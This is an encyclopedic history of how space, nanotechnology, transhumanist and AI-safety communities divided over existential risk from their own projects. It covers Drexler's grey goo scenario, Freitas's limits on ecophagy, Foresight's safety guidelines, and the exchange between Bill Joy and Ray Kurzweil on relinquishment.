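# How technology-enthusiast communities divided over existential risk from their own projects

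## Pro-technology movements and the risks they named

A pro-technology movement is a group of people who organise to speed up a technology they expect to greatly improve human life. Since the 1970s such movements have formed around space settlement, life extension, artificial intelligence (AI) and molecular nanotechnology. Molecular nanotechnology is the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to build products by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. Several of these movements later divided over whether their technology could destroy humanity. The arguments began among supporters of nanotechnology in the 1980s and had reached AI companies and synthetic biology by the 2020s. Many of the people who warned of the danger had first helped build the technology or admired it.

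Historians also call this outlook technological enthusiasm. McCray (2012), in *California Dreamin’*, describes enthusiasts as people confident that technology offered practical answers to economic and social problems. He coined the word "visioneer", from "visionary" and "engineer", for their leaders, who made detailed engineering studies of things nobody could yet build, then sought money and publicity to get them built. Many visioneers worked outside the federal grant system that pays for most American science and relied on gifts from entrepreneurs, private foundations and curious citizens. McCray presents them as rebels against the mood of the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth*, published in 1972 by the Club of Rome, an association of businessmen, politicians and scientists, warned that the world could run out of resources. The visioneers set out to show that engineers could get round the limits.

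Pro-technology movements did not fit neatly on the left-right political spectrum. Both Jerry Brown, California's Democratic governor, and Ronald Reagan supported the pro-space movement. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* therefore adds a vertical axis, with an "up wing" of techno-utopians and a "down wing" of critics concerned with environmental justice.

### Transhumanism, superintelligence and existential risk

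Transhumanism is the movement for using technology to overcome human biological limits, such as ageing and limited intelligence. Its supporters think of it as very old. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the philosopher Bostrom begins with a desire for new capacities that he considers as old as humanity. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024) starts the modern story in Britain after the First World War, when the geneticist J.B.S. Haldane and the crystallographer J.D. Bernal argued that scientists would learn to control human evolution.

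General AI (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Transhumanists wanted both long before any company set out to build them, partly because they hoped such machines would solve ageing and disease.

Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2003 as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in Gleiberman, *Effective Altruism*, 2023). The anthropologist Farman, in *Transhumanism* (2022), finds it paradoxical that Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes a future in which people live on but never become posthuman. By that standard, a society that permanently gave up advanced technology might cause an existential catastrophe. Two people can therefore take opposite sides on whether to build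 something and both say, in good faith, that they are reducing existential risk.

### Why enthusiasts saw the dangers early

Enthusiasts named these risks partly because of the questions they asked. According to McCray, they wanted to know whether an invention was possible and seldom worried about whether it would make money or whether anyone needed it. Someone has to take a machine seriously before working out what it might do if misused or left uncontrolled. A Stanford engineering professor said of Drexler in 1991, "I don't think he should be taken seriously". A scientist of that opinion had no reason to write about accidents with Drexler's machines, which Drexler himself had warned about in 1986.

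The enthusiasts also had more to lose, by their own reasoning, than people who expected technology to change little. In Gleiberman's account, Bostrom argues roughly that the future could hold vastly more lives than the present if people settle space. Settling it sooner would be worth a great deal, but never settling it would lose all of that value, so he concludes that a utilitarian should put avoiding extinction ahead of speed.

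Gleiberman explains the warnings less kindly, as a form of inoculation in which a movement admits its project's flaws in advance so that later attacks do less damage. Her best evidence is a 2002 strategy paper in which the sociologist James Hughes advised transhumanists that they would win more public and political support if they concentrated on making new technologies safe and sharing them fairly. The paper shows that at least one leading transhumanist saw safety as a route to respectability. But it came sixteen years after Drexler's warnings, so it better explains why transhumanists talked more about danger in the 2000s than how they came to think of it. Even if the warnings helped the movement, they could still have been sincere.

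Max More, a founder of modern transhumanism, defined it as including the study of the "potential dangers" of the technologies it favours. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* objects that anyone who found the dangers greater than the benefits would seem to contradict the ideology. If that is right, a member who reaches this conclusion has to leave or try to change what the movement stands for, and either can split the movement.

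Enthusiasts were not always the first to raise concerns about their projects. When the magazine *CoEvolution Quarterly* promoted space colonies in the mid-1970s, much of the protest came from readers who favoured small, simple technology. They objected that the colonies were artificial and ecologically implausible, not that they could cause human extinction.

### From the L5 Society to the AI companies

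The organisations in this history had many people in common. In 1969 the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill asked his best students whether the surface of a planet was the right place for an expanding technological civilisation, and he spent much of the next decade designing settlements in open space. Two admirers, Keith Henson and Carolyn Meinel, started the L5 Society in Tucson, Arizona, to campaign for these settlements. The society was named after a point in space where gravitational forces balance and a colony could hold its position. McCray puts the membership at no more than about 5,000, most of them under thirty-five and with college degrees.

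This movement had also splintered by the early 1980s because of conflicts about the commercial and military use of space, according to *A Future without Limits*, Distillations' review of McCray's book *The Visioneers* (2013). A pro-technology movement can therefore split without any quarrel about human survival, so existential risk alone may not explain a later split.

Drexler had been O'Neill's research assistant and a director of the L5 Society. His work on solar sails, which need extremely thin metal films, led him to think about new ways of making things, and from there to molecular machines. In 1986 he published *Engines of Creation* and founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto with Christine Peterson, then his wife and also active in L5, to promote nanotechnology and prepare for it. They recruited first from the pro-space movement. Reason's *The Conquest of the Future*, another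 review of *The Visioneers*, names two software entrepreneurs among the early supporters, Mitch Kapor of Lotus and John Walker of Autodesk. Programmers whose employers had gone public gave smaller sums. Advocates of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, joined because Drexler's machines might one day repair frozen cells. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky belonged to nearly all these circles. He introduced Drexler's book, supervised his doctorate, publicly supported cryonics and sat on Foresight's board.

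In 1988 Max More and Tom W. Bell, students at the University of Southern California, started a magazine called *Extropy*. They later founded the Extropy Institute and helped run a mailing list. Their readers became known as extropians. They were strongly libertarian transhumanists, and some wanted no state at all. Farman writes that many people from the L5 circle joined them. Bell and Taillandier credit the extropians with bringing together transhumanists who had been organising separately around space, cryonics and nanotechnology. In 1998 a group of extropians including Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make room for other political views. From 2005 to 2024 Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which received extensive funding from the technology industry.

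Eliezer Yudkowsky, another transhumanist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. According to the history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, its mission was to build safe advanced AI. The wiki *Timeline of AI safety* records that this mission shifted from creating a friendly AI to reducing the risk of an unfriendly one, and names the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders of the early field. According to the same timeline, AI safety separated from transhumanism after 2013, in the period when OpenAI began.

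The connection to the AI companies is looser than the earlier ones. OpenAI and DeepMind pursue general AI, which Bell and Taillandier call a long-standing transhumanist ambition. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, a research institute critical of the big AI firms, goes further and presents transhumanism and related ideas as a main motive for building it. McCray can trace the link from L5 to Foresight through Drexler and Peterson, who brought their experience from one to the other. The evidence linking the extropians to the companies consists more of shared aims and donors, and an engineer may want to build general AI for money or out of curiosity, without any influence from transhumanism.

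People in these circles also disagreed about how the future would arrive. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, compared projects in cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence and found different ideas of what drives history: free individuals who remake themselves, markets that organize scattered knowledge, or a rational adding-up of everyone's interests over the long term. Someone who trusts the market to sort good inventions from bad has little reason to want an authority that decides which technology should come first, while someone who adds up interests over thousands of years may well want one. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* finds a similar range in transhumanist writing, from utopias to warnings of catastrophe.

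### Four answers to the danger

Four positions recur in these disputes. Some people want to build faster because they think delay would cause more deaths than the technology would. Others want to build protection first, by speeding up defensive technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. A smaller number would give up a line of research whose results they judge too dangerous. Still others deny that the danger is real, usually because they think the feared machine cannot work or is too far off to matter.

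Among people who accept that a danger is real, views on how to respond depend largely on whether they think humanity could survive its first mistake. In Bell and Taillandier's summary, Bostrom did not expect markets to cope, because societies normally learn about hazards by trial and error, and a disaster that kills everyone leaves nobody to learn. Preventing such a disaster also earns little money now, even if it would matter enormously later. Bostrom therefore wanted governments and other international actors to coordinate. Supporters of building faster have to reject part of this argument or show that waiting is deadlier. Those who want to stop accept most of it, but they need a way to make everyone else stop too.

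Denying that a technology could be dangerous usually means denying its benefits too. If no machine can place atoms at will, runaway machines are impossible, and so is the material abundance that Drexler hoped for. An enthusiast could accept a warning about the technology much more easily than a claim that it can't work.

### How to tell whether a split changed anything

Participants and commentators have credited these splits with changing what scientists worked on, how much the public trusted them, and what people mean by "AI safety". Such claims are easy to make in hindsight, and documents from the time deserve more weight than memoirs. The parties were often also engaged in boundary work, a group of scientists' effort to define who and what counts as science in their field, which gave both sides reasons to misremember why a dispute ended as it did. McCray, in an extract in Foresight Institute's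 *A brief history of nanotechnology*, describes the nanotechnology dispute as partly a contest over who had the authority to speak for the subject.

Good evidence that a split changed research agendas would be that funders later shifted their grants in the direction one side had argued for and gave the dispute as their reason. The order of events can also rule out some explanations. McCray writes that the scientists and officials who put together the US National Nanotechnology Initiative in the late 1990s largely ignored Drexler's contributions, so the public quarrels of 2000 and later may have reinforced his exclusion but cannot have started it. McCray also suggests that without Drexler, thousands of researchers would probably still be doing nanotechnology, perhaps under another name or as a more fragmented field.

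Funders may have favored other work from the start. According to Foresight's history, Drexler's vision conflicted with the funding priorities of mainstream science and its focus on near-term applications. The history cites McCray's estimate that the US government would have spent close to $25 billion on nanotechnology-related research by the end of Barack Obama's presidency, and adds that the overwhelming majority went to mainstream nanotechnology. Chemists and materials scientists had a strong claim on that money whether or not anyone feared self-copying machines. Foresight does have its own reason to prefer a funding explanation to the other obvious one, that the machines were infeasible. One way to test infeasibility is to look at well-funded groups outside the quarrel, for instance in other countries. If they tried to build such machines and failed, the split probably made little difference.

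The amounts spent on AI safety are easier to find than the reasons for the spending. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, and grants that OpenAI has offered since 2023 for work on the safety of superhuman AI. This is fair evidence that belief in the risk has led to funding. Crediting the split between builders and critics would require evidence that donors gave, or researchers changed subject, because of it.

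To measure how a dispute affected public trust, researchers need to survey people with the same question before and after it, and preferably ask whether they had heard of it. If hardly anyone had, an accident, a film or a round of layoffs is more likely to have caused any change in trust.

Gleiberman argues that Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" gave way to "AI safety" as part of the transhumanists' turn towards respectability. Dated texts could help test this claim. A letter or funding proposal in which someone recommends the new phrase as more respectable would support her argument. If computer scientists outside the movement were already using the phrase for their own problems, the change would have come more from newcomers to the field than from any quarrel among transhumanists.

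## The Foresight Institute and self-replicating machines, 1986–2006

Chemists usually make a new molecule by mixing huge numbers of other molecules in a liquid and letting them collide at random. They can choose a temperature and solvent that favour the reaction they want, but they cannot send a particular molecule to a particular spot. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed machines, which he called assemblers, that could do this. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule at the end of a tiny arm and press it against a chosen point on a growing structure, so that a bond formed only there. By repeating this step with other molecules, it would build a solid object to an atomically exact design.

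Drexler's main evidence that molecular machines can build things was the living cell, where ribosomes follow genetic instructions to link amino acids into proteins. He expected engineers to design new proteins, use them to make sturdier machines, and use those machines to make general-purpose assemblers. The chemist Richard Smalley later argued that assemblers could not work. Inside Foresight, people assumed assemblers were feasible and debated how to keep them safe.

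### Why the machines had to copy themselves

One assembler would be far too slow to make anything of useful size. Drexler assumed that an arm could place about a million atoms a second. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a single arm would need 1.6 billion years to build one gram. Drexler proposed having assemblers build more assemblers until there were enough to do the job together. He called a machine that could copy itself a replicator.

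*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's estimate of how fast a replicator could copy itself. He estimated that its working parts, including a simple computer, would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, but allowed for a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about seventeen minutes, roughly as fast as a bacterium in good conditions.

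A replicator that copies itself every 1,000 seconds would make thirty-six copies in ten hours if it worked alone. But each copy also makes copies, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds and reaches 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, in ten hours. If the machines were pure carbon, all 69 billion would weigh little more than a milligram. After nineteen hours they would weigh several tonnes, and within thirty hours they would contain more carbon than all living things on Earth. Nearly all of the growth comes in the last few hours, so someone who waited until the machines were easy to see would have very little time left.

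In a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", Drexler described what might happen if such machines could feed on living things. Artificial plants might crowd out real ones. Tough artificial bacteria that ate almost anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem, although Drexler noted that the machines need be neither grey nor gooey. "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers", he concluded. He thought dangerous replicators might be impossible to stop without preparation, and most of his proposals were about how to prepare. The chapter also covered deliberate use, noting that a government with replicators could build up an arsenal very quickly.

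### Heat, sulphur and time to react

Drexler's doubling example leaves out everything that might slow the machines down. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first systematic attempt to account for those limits. "Global ecophagy" was Robert Freitas's term for machines consuming the living world. Freitas, who worked at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company in Texas, was responding to a debate that the computer scientist Bill Joy had started in April 2000 by calling on researchers to give up such work.

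He began with a worse case than Drexler's. The smallest replicator he thought plausible had about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in 100 seconds. Living things weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg in total and are 23 per cent carbon, so carbon-based machines could reach about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg before the carbon ran out. With unchecked exponential growth, a single machine and its copies would reach that mass in 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

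He then accounted for obstacles. Machines that drifted on the wind at ten metres a second would need about a month to cover the planet from one starting point. This would limit a laboratory accident much more than an attack, because an attacker could release machines at a million evenly spaced sites and cut the travel time to forty minutes. The designs of the time also contained much more sulphur than living tissue does, and waiting for enough of it might slow copying by a factor of up to forty-one, though better designs might need less.

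Freitas focused mainly on waste heat. He assumed that breaking and making chemical bonds would release about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of new machine. If the machines worked too fast, they would boil or burn their own food. The planet can shed extra heat only by getting warmer and radiating more into space. Freitas therefore calculated the shortest possible time for the machines' last doubling by dividing the heat it would release by the difference between what the Earth radiates at a given temperature and what it receives from the sun.

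| Average surface temperature during the last doubling | Shortest time at 100 MJ/kg | Shortest time at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (about 4 °C of warming in Freitas's model) | about 20 months | about 14 hours |
| 27 °C | about 4 months | about 3 hours |
| 100 °C (water boils) | about 12 days | about 17 minutes |

Based on the 100-megajoule figure, machines that kept global warming to about 4 °C would need about twenty months to finish. Freitas considered that much warming close to the threshold at which climate scientists would notice immediately. Faster machines would run hotter, and satellites could detect them sooner. Slower ones might not be detectable from their heat alone, but they would need many years, and plants would grow back in the meantime.

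The right-hand column of the table shows how much depends on the assumption about energy. Drexler had estimated that nearly reversible chemistry might release as little as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, and at that level the last doubling could take minutes without boiling any water. Freitas replied that nobody had a design anywhere near that efficient, and that plants and other organisms, after aeons of evolution, use about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon they fix. His argument is a good reason to expect early replicators to release a lot of heat, but it doesn't show that later ones would.

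Freitas's worst case for warning time was "gray dust", solar-powered machines that float in the air and build themselves from carbon dioxide and other gases. They could block out the sun in about two days. Only three and a half hours would pass between a 1 per cent dimming, which instruments of the time could detect, and complete darkness. Freitas hoped that better dust monitors would detect the machines earlier. For the clean-up, he proposed launching flying nanorobots from a million sites around the world to sweep the atmosphere with a fine net. His conclusion that defenders would have time to act therefore assumes that they already have molecular nanotechnology in place.

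Readers on the extropians' mailing list found these gaps within weeks. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had relied on generalities, but concluded that the matter was far from settled. A reply in the same thread, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, argued that there might be no safe path to the technology even if Freitas was right in every detail. According to the reply, the first nanotechnology weapons to matter in a war would be things like diamond-hard jet fighters, followed by mass-produced nuclear weapons, and humanity would have to survive an arms race in those before anyone could turn the biosphere to dust.

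Freitas wanted an immediate international moratorium on building self-copying machines that could forage for themselves, though he would have let researchers continue simulating them in software. He also called for constant infrared monitoring of the Earth's surface and a long-term research programme on defences. Freitas worked for a nanotechnology company and was writing in the same months as Joy. Both wanted researchers to give something up, but Freitas would have banned only one kind of machine, which he thought very unlikely to arise by accident, and let the rest of the field continue.

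### Shields, sealed laboratories and who should be first

Drexler had set out his own remedies in 1986. He did not think a ban would hold, because the technology promised too much wealth and military power for every country to refuse it. He wanted democracies to develop it first, and openly, so that they could build defences before a hostile government built weapons. The plan's weakness is that it requires other governments to trust the leader. A country that falls behind can't easily tell whether the leader intends defence or conquest, and may race harder because of it.

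Until the defences existed, researchers would work in sealed assembler laboratories, tiny containers in which they could build and test molecular machines by remote control. Only data could leave the container. The public would get "limited assemblers", which could make a range of approved products but not copy themselves.

The long-term defence was active shields, swarms of small machines that would patrol the environment, recognise dangerous replicators and destroy them. Drexler compared them to white blood cells. Joy objected that such a shield might develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the living world itself. Neil Jacobstein, who led the drafting of Foresight's safety rules, partly conceded this in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006), accepting that skilled attackers might compromise a shield and turn it on itself. He answered that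 the human immune system also fails in this way and that people are still much better off with one. The comparison is limited because an autoimmune disease harms one patient at a time, whereas a faulty planetary shield could harm everyone at once.

Freitas and Merkle defended shields by arguing that attempts to block the research would fail and would mostly hold back the responsible groups who might otherwise have built defences. They concluded that a ban would leave the world more dangerous. Their argument works only if some people would evade a ban and if defence can keep up with attack, and Joy doubted the second condition.

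Another question was who would control a shield. A single authority with machines in every field and river would have enormous power even if the machines worked perfectly. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a later chapter, addresses this problem by discussing "multipolar" active shields, or defences spread among many parties.

### The guidelines of 2000

Members of Foresight had talked about safety rules for more than a decade before they wrote any down. In February 1999 the institute and a sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, held a three-day workshop in Monterey, California. The dozen participants included Drexler, Peterson, Jacobstein, Merkle and the law professor Glenn Reynolds. They modelled their rules on those that the US National Institutes of Health had issued for recombinant DNA after biologists met at Asilomar in 1975.

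According to Jacobstein, the participants were still debating whether their draft was ready for wide publication when Joy's article came out. They invited Joy to a session in May 2000, where he suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. On 14 June the institute announced the first public version in *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000). Joy's article may have hurried publication, but it cannot be why the group began writing rules, since the workshop took place more than a year before the article appeared.

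The central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Most of the technical provisions were ways of making sure of that, as the text from the Foresight Institute sets out:

- A replicator should depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside.
- Its stored blueprint should be encrypted so that any copying error scrambles the whole thing. A living cell with a small mutation often survives and passes it on, but a replicator with a scrambled blueprint could build nothing, so it could not evolve.
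- Designers should build in expiry dates, and replicating systems should leave a record that investigators can trace.
- Only responsible parties who had agreed to the guidelines should receive the means to develop the technology, while most finished products could be sold freely.

The guidelines were voluntary, and their drafters hoped that cheaper insurance and access to markets would reward compliance. As a group, they declined to endorse any treaty, reasoning that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. Voluntary rules have the same problem, since a reckless developer can ignore them even more easily than a ban. The drafters knew this, and wrote that the guidelines would eventually need to become specific enough to form the basis of a law.

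The comparison with recombinant DNA is also less reassuring than the drafters suggested. They pointed out that privately funded laboratories had voluntarily sent their experiments for review. But those laboratories were already splicing genes, and reviewers had real experiments to judge. In 2000 nobody could build a molecular replicator, so a company gave up nothing by promising not to release one, and the promise was little evidence of how it would behave once it could build one.

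### Factories without free-roaming replicators

By 2004 Drexler was arguing that self-replicating machines were unnecessary. He and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that June in *Nanotechnology*, a journal of the Institute of Physics. Phoenix was research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small non-profit that he and Mike Treder had founded in 2002 to study how molecular manufacturing would affect society.

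Their paper describes a factory in which nanoscale tools fixed in place make small blocks, larger tools join the blocks, and the process continues until the product is finished. None of the tools can move about, gather its own materials or mutate. The 2004 edition of the Foresight Institute's guidelines illustrates the safety benefit by comparing a machine taken out of such a factory to a light bulb out of its socket, since both would be inert.

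A factory like this can still make the parts for a second factory, and the two can make parts for two more, so total capacity doubles just as it does with replicators. The "exponential" in the paper's title refers to this doubling, which allowed Drexler to drop the free-roaming machines without giving up the promise of abundance. The growth stops as soon as the owner stops supplying raw material, power or instructions. Whether the factory counts as self-replicating depends partly on the definition. In the 2004 guidelines, "replicator" means only a device that contains both the machinery and the instructions needed to build another like itself.

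Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone could deliberately build a runaway replicator ("grey goo"). They thought it would be very hard to build and of little benefit to its builder, and they recommended prohibiting anything of the kind. They worried more about ordinary weapons made in molecular factories, which would be easier to build and which governments would pay for. A country that could go from prototype to mass production in days might frighten its rivals into striking first. On this view, the main remedy is arms control, and engineering safeguards against leaks do little to help.

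The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology also worried about the effects of peaceful use. The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004), a collection of workshop papers, cites Phoenix and Treder on the possibility that unlimited production by assemblers could bring down the world economy. This danger would result from the technology working as its supporters hoped, and none of the safeguards in the 2000 guidelines would have addressed it.

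Some supporters of nanotechnology thought the reassurance went too far. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* accepts that safe factory designs would prevent the accidental creation of replicators, but argues that grey goo would remain a threat because someone might make replicators deliberately, spread them thinly through the environment and only then set them to multiply. Before such an attack became possible, the world would therefore need an immune system able to find replicators at very low concentrations. Phoenix and Drexler could agree that the attack was possible. The disagreement was over how likely anyone was to attempt it, and therefore how much effort the defence deserved compared with arms control.

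### Whether Drexler changed his mind

The Institute of Physics presented the paper as a confession. Its press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), said Drexler "admits" that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. Foresight, in a release reproduced in its *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004), blamed an "overactive fear" of grey goo and treated the paper as a scientific answer to it.

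A week later, Drexler (2004) gave his own account in *You have been 'grey gooed'*. In 1986 he had feared that the public would be too taken with nanotechnology's benefits to notice its risks, so he sketched a worst case. He had expected this to cause some discomfort, but had not foreseen that swarms of "nanobugs" would dominate the public's idea of the subject. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe only the benefits. If he could do it again, he would pick a less catchy name than grey goo and talk sooner about desktop factories with a fan and small rubber feet. He wrote that researchers had begun discarding small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier.

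Documents from the time support him on that last point. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of the 1991 book *Unbounding the Future* by Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, describes a factory with no self-replicating machines and says outright that the chief danger is abuse, not accidents. The chapter argues that a replicator able to live in the wild, like a car that forages for fuel in the forest, would be harder to design, more expensive and no more useful. It also quotes Merkle, who had told Foresight's first conference that a machine able to make every part from natural compounds would waste time and energy in a factory that already had the parts. The book appeared nine years before Joy's article and thirteen before the paper with Phoenix, so public fear of grey goo cannot have first led Drexler to this position.

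Drexler revised his view of grey goo between 1986 and 1991. *Engines of Creation* warned in 1986 that it could start with a simple laboratory accident. By 1991 he had argued in print that such an accident could happen only if someone had first spent years deliberately building a machine that was already almost a disaster. In 2004 he mainly changed his emphasis, calling the scenario an "obsolete distraction" at a time when it was embarrassing the field. He never withdrew the claim that runaway replication is physically possible.

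Outsiders could miss the revision. In 2000, nine years after *Unbounding the Future*, most of the technical rules in Foresight's guidelines, its main public statement on safety, still concerned replicators. A reader who knew only the guidelines could reasonably have supposed that molecular manufacturing depended on replicators.

### The guidelines after 2004

Foresight revised its guidelines to match the paper. In version 4, published in October 2004, it told designers of molecular manufacturing systems to use no self-replicating machines, and to avoid replicators for any other purpose except in approved and controlled circumstances. It also turned the guidelines into three scorecards, for professionals, industry and governments. Users scored themselves from zero to five on each item, up to a maximum of 40 for professionals and companies and 55 for governments. The system had no inspector,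 pass mark or penalty for a low score.

Jacobstein defended this approach in version 6, a draft of April 2006. He argued that professional ethics and "soft law" were at least as effective as formal law in preventing unsafe practices, though he saw a place for both. He also gave more weight to the threats that Phoenix and Drexler had put first. Reynolds's law students had examined existing arms treaties and concluded that weapons made with molecular nanotechnology might fall outside them. Jacobstein was willing to add particular weapons to the treaties but opposed restricting the manufacturing technology itself, partly because countries that obeyed the restrictions would fall behind countries that did not. He noted that China already had an active nanotechnology programme.

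The workshop originally aimed to get organisations that funded molecular nanotechnology research to adopt the guidelines. Jacobstein conceded that "explicit discussion of long term risks and potential regulation of industry made acceptance difficult". His history of the revisions lists many people who commented on drafts, including Joy, and the congressional testimony and conferences where Foresight's members presented the guidelines. It names no company or government agency that agreed to follow them.

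## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research, and public fear of grey goo

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, spoke at Foresight's first nanotechnology conference in October 1989, more than ten years before he called on researchers to give up the most dangerous parts of the field. He explained his change of mind in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), the April cover story of the technology magazine *Wired*. *Engines of Creation* had calmed him when he first read it in the 1980s, because he saw no need to hurry if abundance was coming. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work, and he went back to software.

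Two conversations brought Joy back to the subject. In autumn 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with intelligent robots and gave him part of a forthcoming book about it. One passage described people becoming so dependent on machines that they could no longer switch them off. Joy saw some merit in the reasoning, although its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Then, in summer 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told Joy that electronic circuits made from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread Drexler, found Drexler's safeguards naive, and concluded that the breakthrough needed to build assemblers was likely within twenty years.

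That conclusion went well beyond what Hasslacher had told Joy. A molecule that switches a current is a circuit part and cannot build anything. Joy expected molecular electronics to be so profitable that investors would also fund the rest of nanotechnology. Nobody had built an assembler by 2020, when the twenty years ended.

### The argument for relinquishment

Joy began with self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a machine or organism that copies itself can start small and spread. He had spent twenty-five years working on computer networks, where runaway copying can at worst bring down the system. Engineered germs, nanomachines and intelligent robots could multiply out of control in the physical world. The premise was best supported for germs, which already copy themselves. Nobody had made a nanomachine or a robot that could do so outside a laboratory.

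He then argued that individuals would be able to cause this kind of harm. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had usually been large. With the new technologies, he thought, knowledge alone would be enough, a danger he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Far more people would then pose a potential threat. If a million people had the means, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using them in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. Joy didn't estimate how many people would have the means, and he probably overstated what knowledge alone makes possible, since laboratory work also takes equipment and practice.

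Joy's third premise was that companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to sell, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. Each step would look sensible and profitable on its own, and nobody would profit from publicising the dangers. Joy also feared that research would continue out of momentum. The physicists who built the atomic bomb had started because they feared Hitler would get one, but they carried on after Germany surrendered.

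Joy rejected escape into space because it would leave most of humanity behind and those who fled might take the danger with them. He also rejected defensive shields, because they would not be ready in time and developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. That left relinquishment, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

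Joy's main precedent was biological weapons. The United States had given them up unilaterally, reasoning that they would be costly to invent and easy for rogue states or terrorists to copy. International treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. To enforce something similar for the new technologies, inspectors would have to check companies and online activity on a scale never tried before. Companies would need new protection for their trade secrets, and scientists would have to swear an ethical oath and report colleagues who broke it. Joy admitted that many people would resist the loss of privacy.

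The biological weapons precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it, as Russian President Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged by 1992. Biological weapons also had almost no commercial value, so giving them up cost industry very little. Joy expected the new technologies to be enormously valuable, and if he was right, giving them up would be much harder.

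Joy also never listed the research he wanted people to stop, so his critics had to guess how much he meant. At a conference that autumn, according to a news item reproduced by the Foresight Institute, he complained that some people had misread him as calling for research bans when he only wanted common sense. The complaint is only partly fair, because he had proposed limits on knowledge and a worldwide system of inspection in his essay, which went beyond common sense.

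### Why Joy's name mattered

Joy called himself a generalist and had little expertise in nanotechnology or biology. But his reputation came from computing, and nobody could plausibly say that he feared machines or did not understand them. He had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, worked on the Java programming language and helped design three microprocessor architectures. According to Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, President Clinton had also appointed him in 1997 to co-chair a committee that advised on information technology.

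Fellow technologists quickly noticed the attention Joy's essay was getting. Karin (2000), who directed a supercomputing partnership, wrote in July that it was "getting a lot of buzz" and that CNN had interviewed Joy about it. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, wrote that the warnings were not entirely new and had drawn so much attention because they came from Joy. He compared Joy to George Soros, the currency speculator, whose mild criticisms of capitalism made news because he had profited so much from it. Joy's standing shows that a capable engineer found the danger believable, but it is little evidence of whether a replicator could survive outdoors, which is a question for chemists and biologists.

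### Kurzweil's narrower ban

Kurzweil agreed with most of Joy's argument. He wrote that in public debates he usually ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies were impossible. He and Joy disagreed about how much research to give up.

Kurzweil took Joy to be calling for an end to whole fields, such as nanotechnology, and thought this could not work. Engineers in many industries were making things smaller for different reasons, so there was no single programme to shut down. He argued that a broad ban would also deny treatment to people with cancer and other diseases, and would push the work underground, where terrorists might be the only ones with the expertise. To show that the good and bad parts of technology depend on one another, he quoted a passage without naming its author, then revealed that Kaczynski had written this one too. Kurzweil rejected Kaczynski's conclusion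 that people should give up the whole system, and wanted to keep it and manage the risks.

Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, meaning narrow rules such as Foresight's ban on machines that can copy themselves in the wild. He also favoured Merkle's idea that a replicator should have to get its instructions from a secure central computer, unlike a living cell, which carries its own instructions in its DNA. He also wanted regulators, defensive technology and computer-assisted police surveillance.

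The best part of Kurzweil's reply is his proposed rule against free-living replicators. It is much easier to define and enforce than a rule against "dangerous knowledge", and a company could obey it and still sell almost everything it wanted to make. But the rule mainly prevents accidents. A terrorist who would ignore a ban on nanotechnology would also ignore a ban on one kind of nanomachine, so Kurzweil's objection that bans drive research underground applies to his own proposal. He had to rely on defences and surveillance against deliberate misuse, and Joy had already argued that defences would come too late.

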